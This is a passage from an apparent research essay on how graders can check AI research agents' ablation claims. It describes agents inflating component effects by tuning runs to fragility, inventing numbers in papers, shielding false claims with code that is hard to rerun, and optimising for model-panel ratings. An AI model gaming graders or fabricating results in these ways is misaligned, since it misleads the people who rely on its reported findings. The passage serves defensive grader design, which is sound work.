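An agent can produce a milder form of fragility by tuning, for example by raising the learning rate until training is barely stable. Removing almost any component will then cause a large drop in performance, which makes that component look important. Small changes in settings can have a large effect on such comparisons. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that an optimizer's speed advantage may shrink when even one hyperparameter is slightly off.

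Scored statements don't solve this by themselves, because if the grader never retunes, the agent will simply learn to predict the inflated drops.

The grader can give every version, including the full recipe, the same small tuning budget, such as three learning rates. It must then use fresh seeds for the final comparison, because the runs that selected the best rate will overstate its performance. If the three rates are equally good and the grader tries each once, the best result will look about 0.0011 better than it should, which is more than the effect the grader is trying to detect. With three runs at each learning rate for selection and 27 more for measurement per version, the full check grows from 297 runs to 396. The search is still not thorough, and a component that needs a very different setting will remain at a disadvantage.

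### Invented numbers

The agent might also report measurements it never made. The research system in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this. While experiments run, software records every result in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. A checking program then extracts the numbers from the finished paper and compares them with the registry. The system rejects the paper if any number in the abstract, experiments section or results section has no match.

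To test the registry, they ran the system on ten topics with and without it, making three attempts at each topic and keeping the best. Without the registry, the number of papers that scored high enough for acceptance rose from three to five, but a manual check found that three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. Ten topics are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows how a reward based on reading the paper can favor fabricated results.

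A registry can't verify that a real measurement answers the question. On one topic, the system compared eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy from small samples. A fault in the experiment gave all eight a bias of exactly zero, and the numbers passed because they were real measurements. The equivalent fault in an ablation is a switch that is meant to remove a component but changes nothing, which makes the component look useless. Liu and colleagues scan the code for ablated versions that are identical and for results typed directly into the program. A grader could also check that each switch changes the calculations during a short trial run.

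How a paper describes its ablation numbers also needs checking. *AutoResearchClaw* ablates its own parts and describes the interaction between two of them, agent debate and automatic repair of failed experiments, as more than additive.

| | Topics completed | Average quality of completed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 |
| Without debate | 10 | 4.25 |
| Without repair | 6 | 4.83 |
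| Without either | 4 | 3.47 |

The description is right for completed topics, since removing both parts loses six topics, while removing one alone loses none and removing the other alone loses four. It is wrong for quality, where removing both loses 2.15 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses (2.16). The quality scores leave out failed topics, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. A grader that required numerical statements about both scores would have caught the difference.

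Reruns are the strongest defense against invented numbers, but they often fail for innocent reasons. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that runs the code behind papers to check their claims. Of 56 planned checks, 24 gave a valid result without repairs and 36 did after three rounds of repair, which left 20 without one. If the grader ignores failed reruns, an agent can protect a false statement by submitting code that is hard to run, but penalizing every failure will punish some honest agents. The fairest solution is probably to have the agent submit its recipe with a working switch for each component and test the switches on the grader's machines before the deadline. Failures after that can reasonably count against the agent.

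### Where no rerun can settle the matter

Some training runs take too much compute to repeat. Each leave-one-out run in Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning took 16,000 GPU-hours, so even a spot check with two runs would take 32,000. A developer that trains its largest model only once can't measure how that model would have scored without a particular component.

The grader can check the agent's statements on smaller models, but a statement that is accurate for those models may be wrong at full size. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. Asking for predictions at several sizes would test whether the agent can predict which effects grow, but only up to the largest size the grader has the compute to test.

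Other results have no agreed score. If an agent writes a survey or proposes a theory, the grader can have a panel of models rate it and measure how the rating changes when something is removed. *YouRA* (2026) did this for the parts of a research system, using ratings from four language models. Across 30 combinations of model and task, every removal significantly lowered the overall rating. This is good evidence that the parts affect the panel's ratings. However, an agent rewarded for predicting such effects would learn what raises those ratings, which may differ from what makes research correct.

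Even a numerical score can leave a gain unexplained if there is no score without the suspected cause to compare it with. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 records of agents taking benchmark tests, looking for shortcuts such as copying a published solution. It measures a shortcut's effect by subtracting the score without it from the score with it, which amounts to a leave-one-out effect. When no score without the shortcut exists, the audit can still show that the agent used it, but not how much it helped.

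Finally, an agent can state every effect correctly and still be wrong about why the components work. In the speedrun, for example, the optimizer Muon adjusts each update to the weights so that it is roughly equally strong in every direction. According to Prime Intellect, Kimi K3 found settings that made the updates almost perfectly even. If Muon worked because of this evenness, the loss should have fallen or stayed the same, but it rose by 0.0021. Each version was run only once, so noise could explain the increase, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried two similar refinements and both also raised the loss.

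An agent that measured the benefit of Muon's adjustment accurately and credited it to evenness would have earned a full attribution reward. The grader could test that explanation by also asking the agent for a prediction about the more even version and scoring it by squared error, like any other statement. AgentX does something similar when it compares an agent's predictions with the training logs. The grader has a basis for rewarding one explanation over another only if they predict different results for some experiment within its budget.
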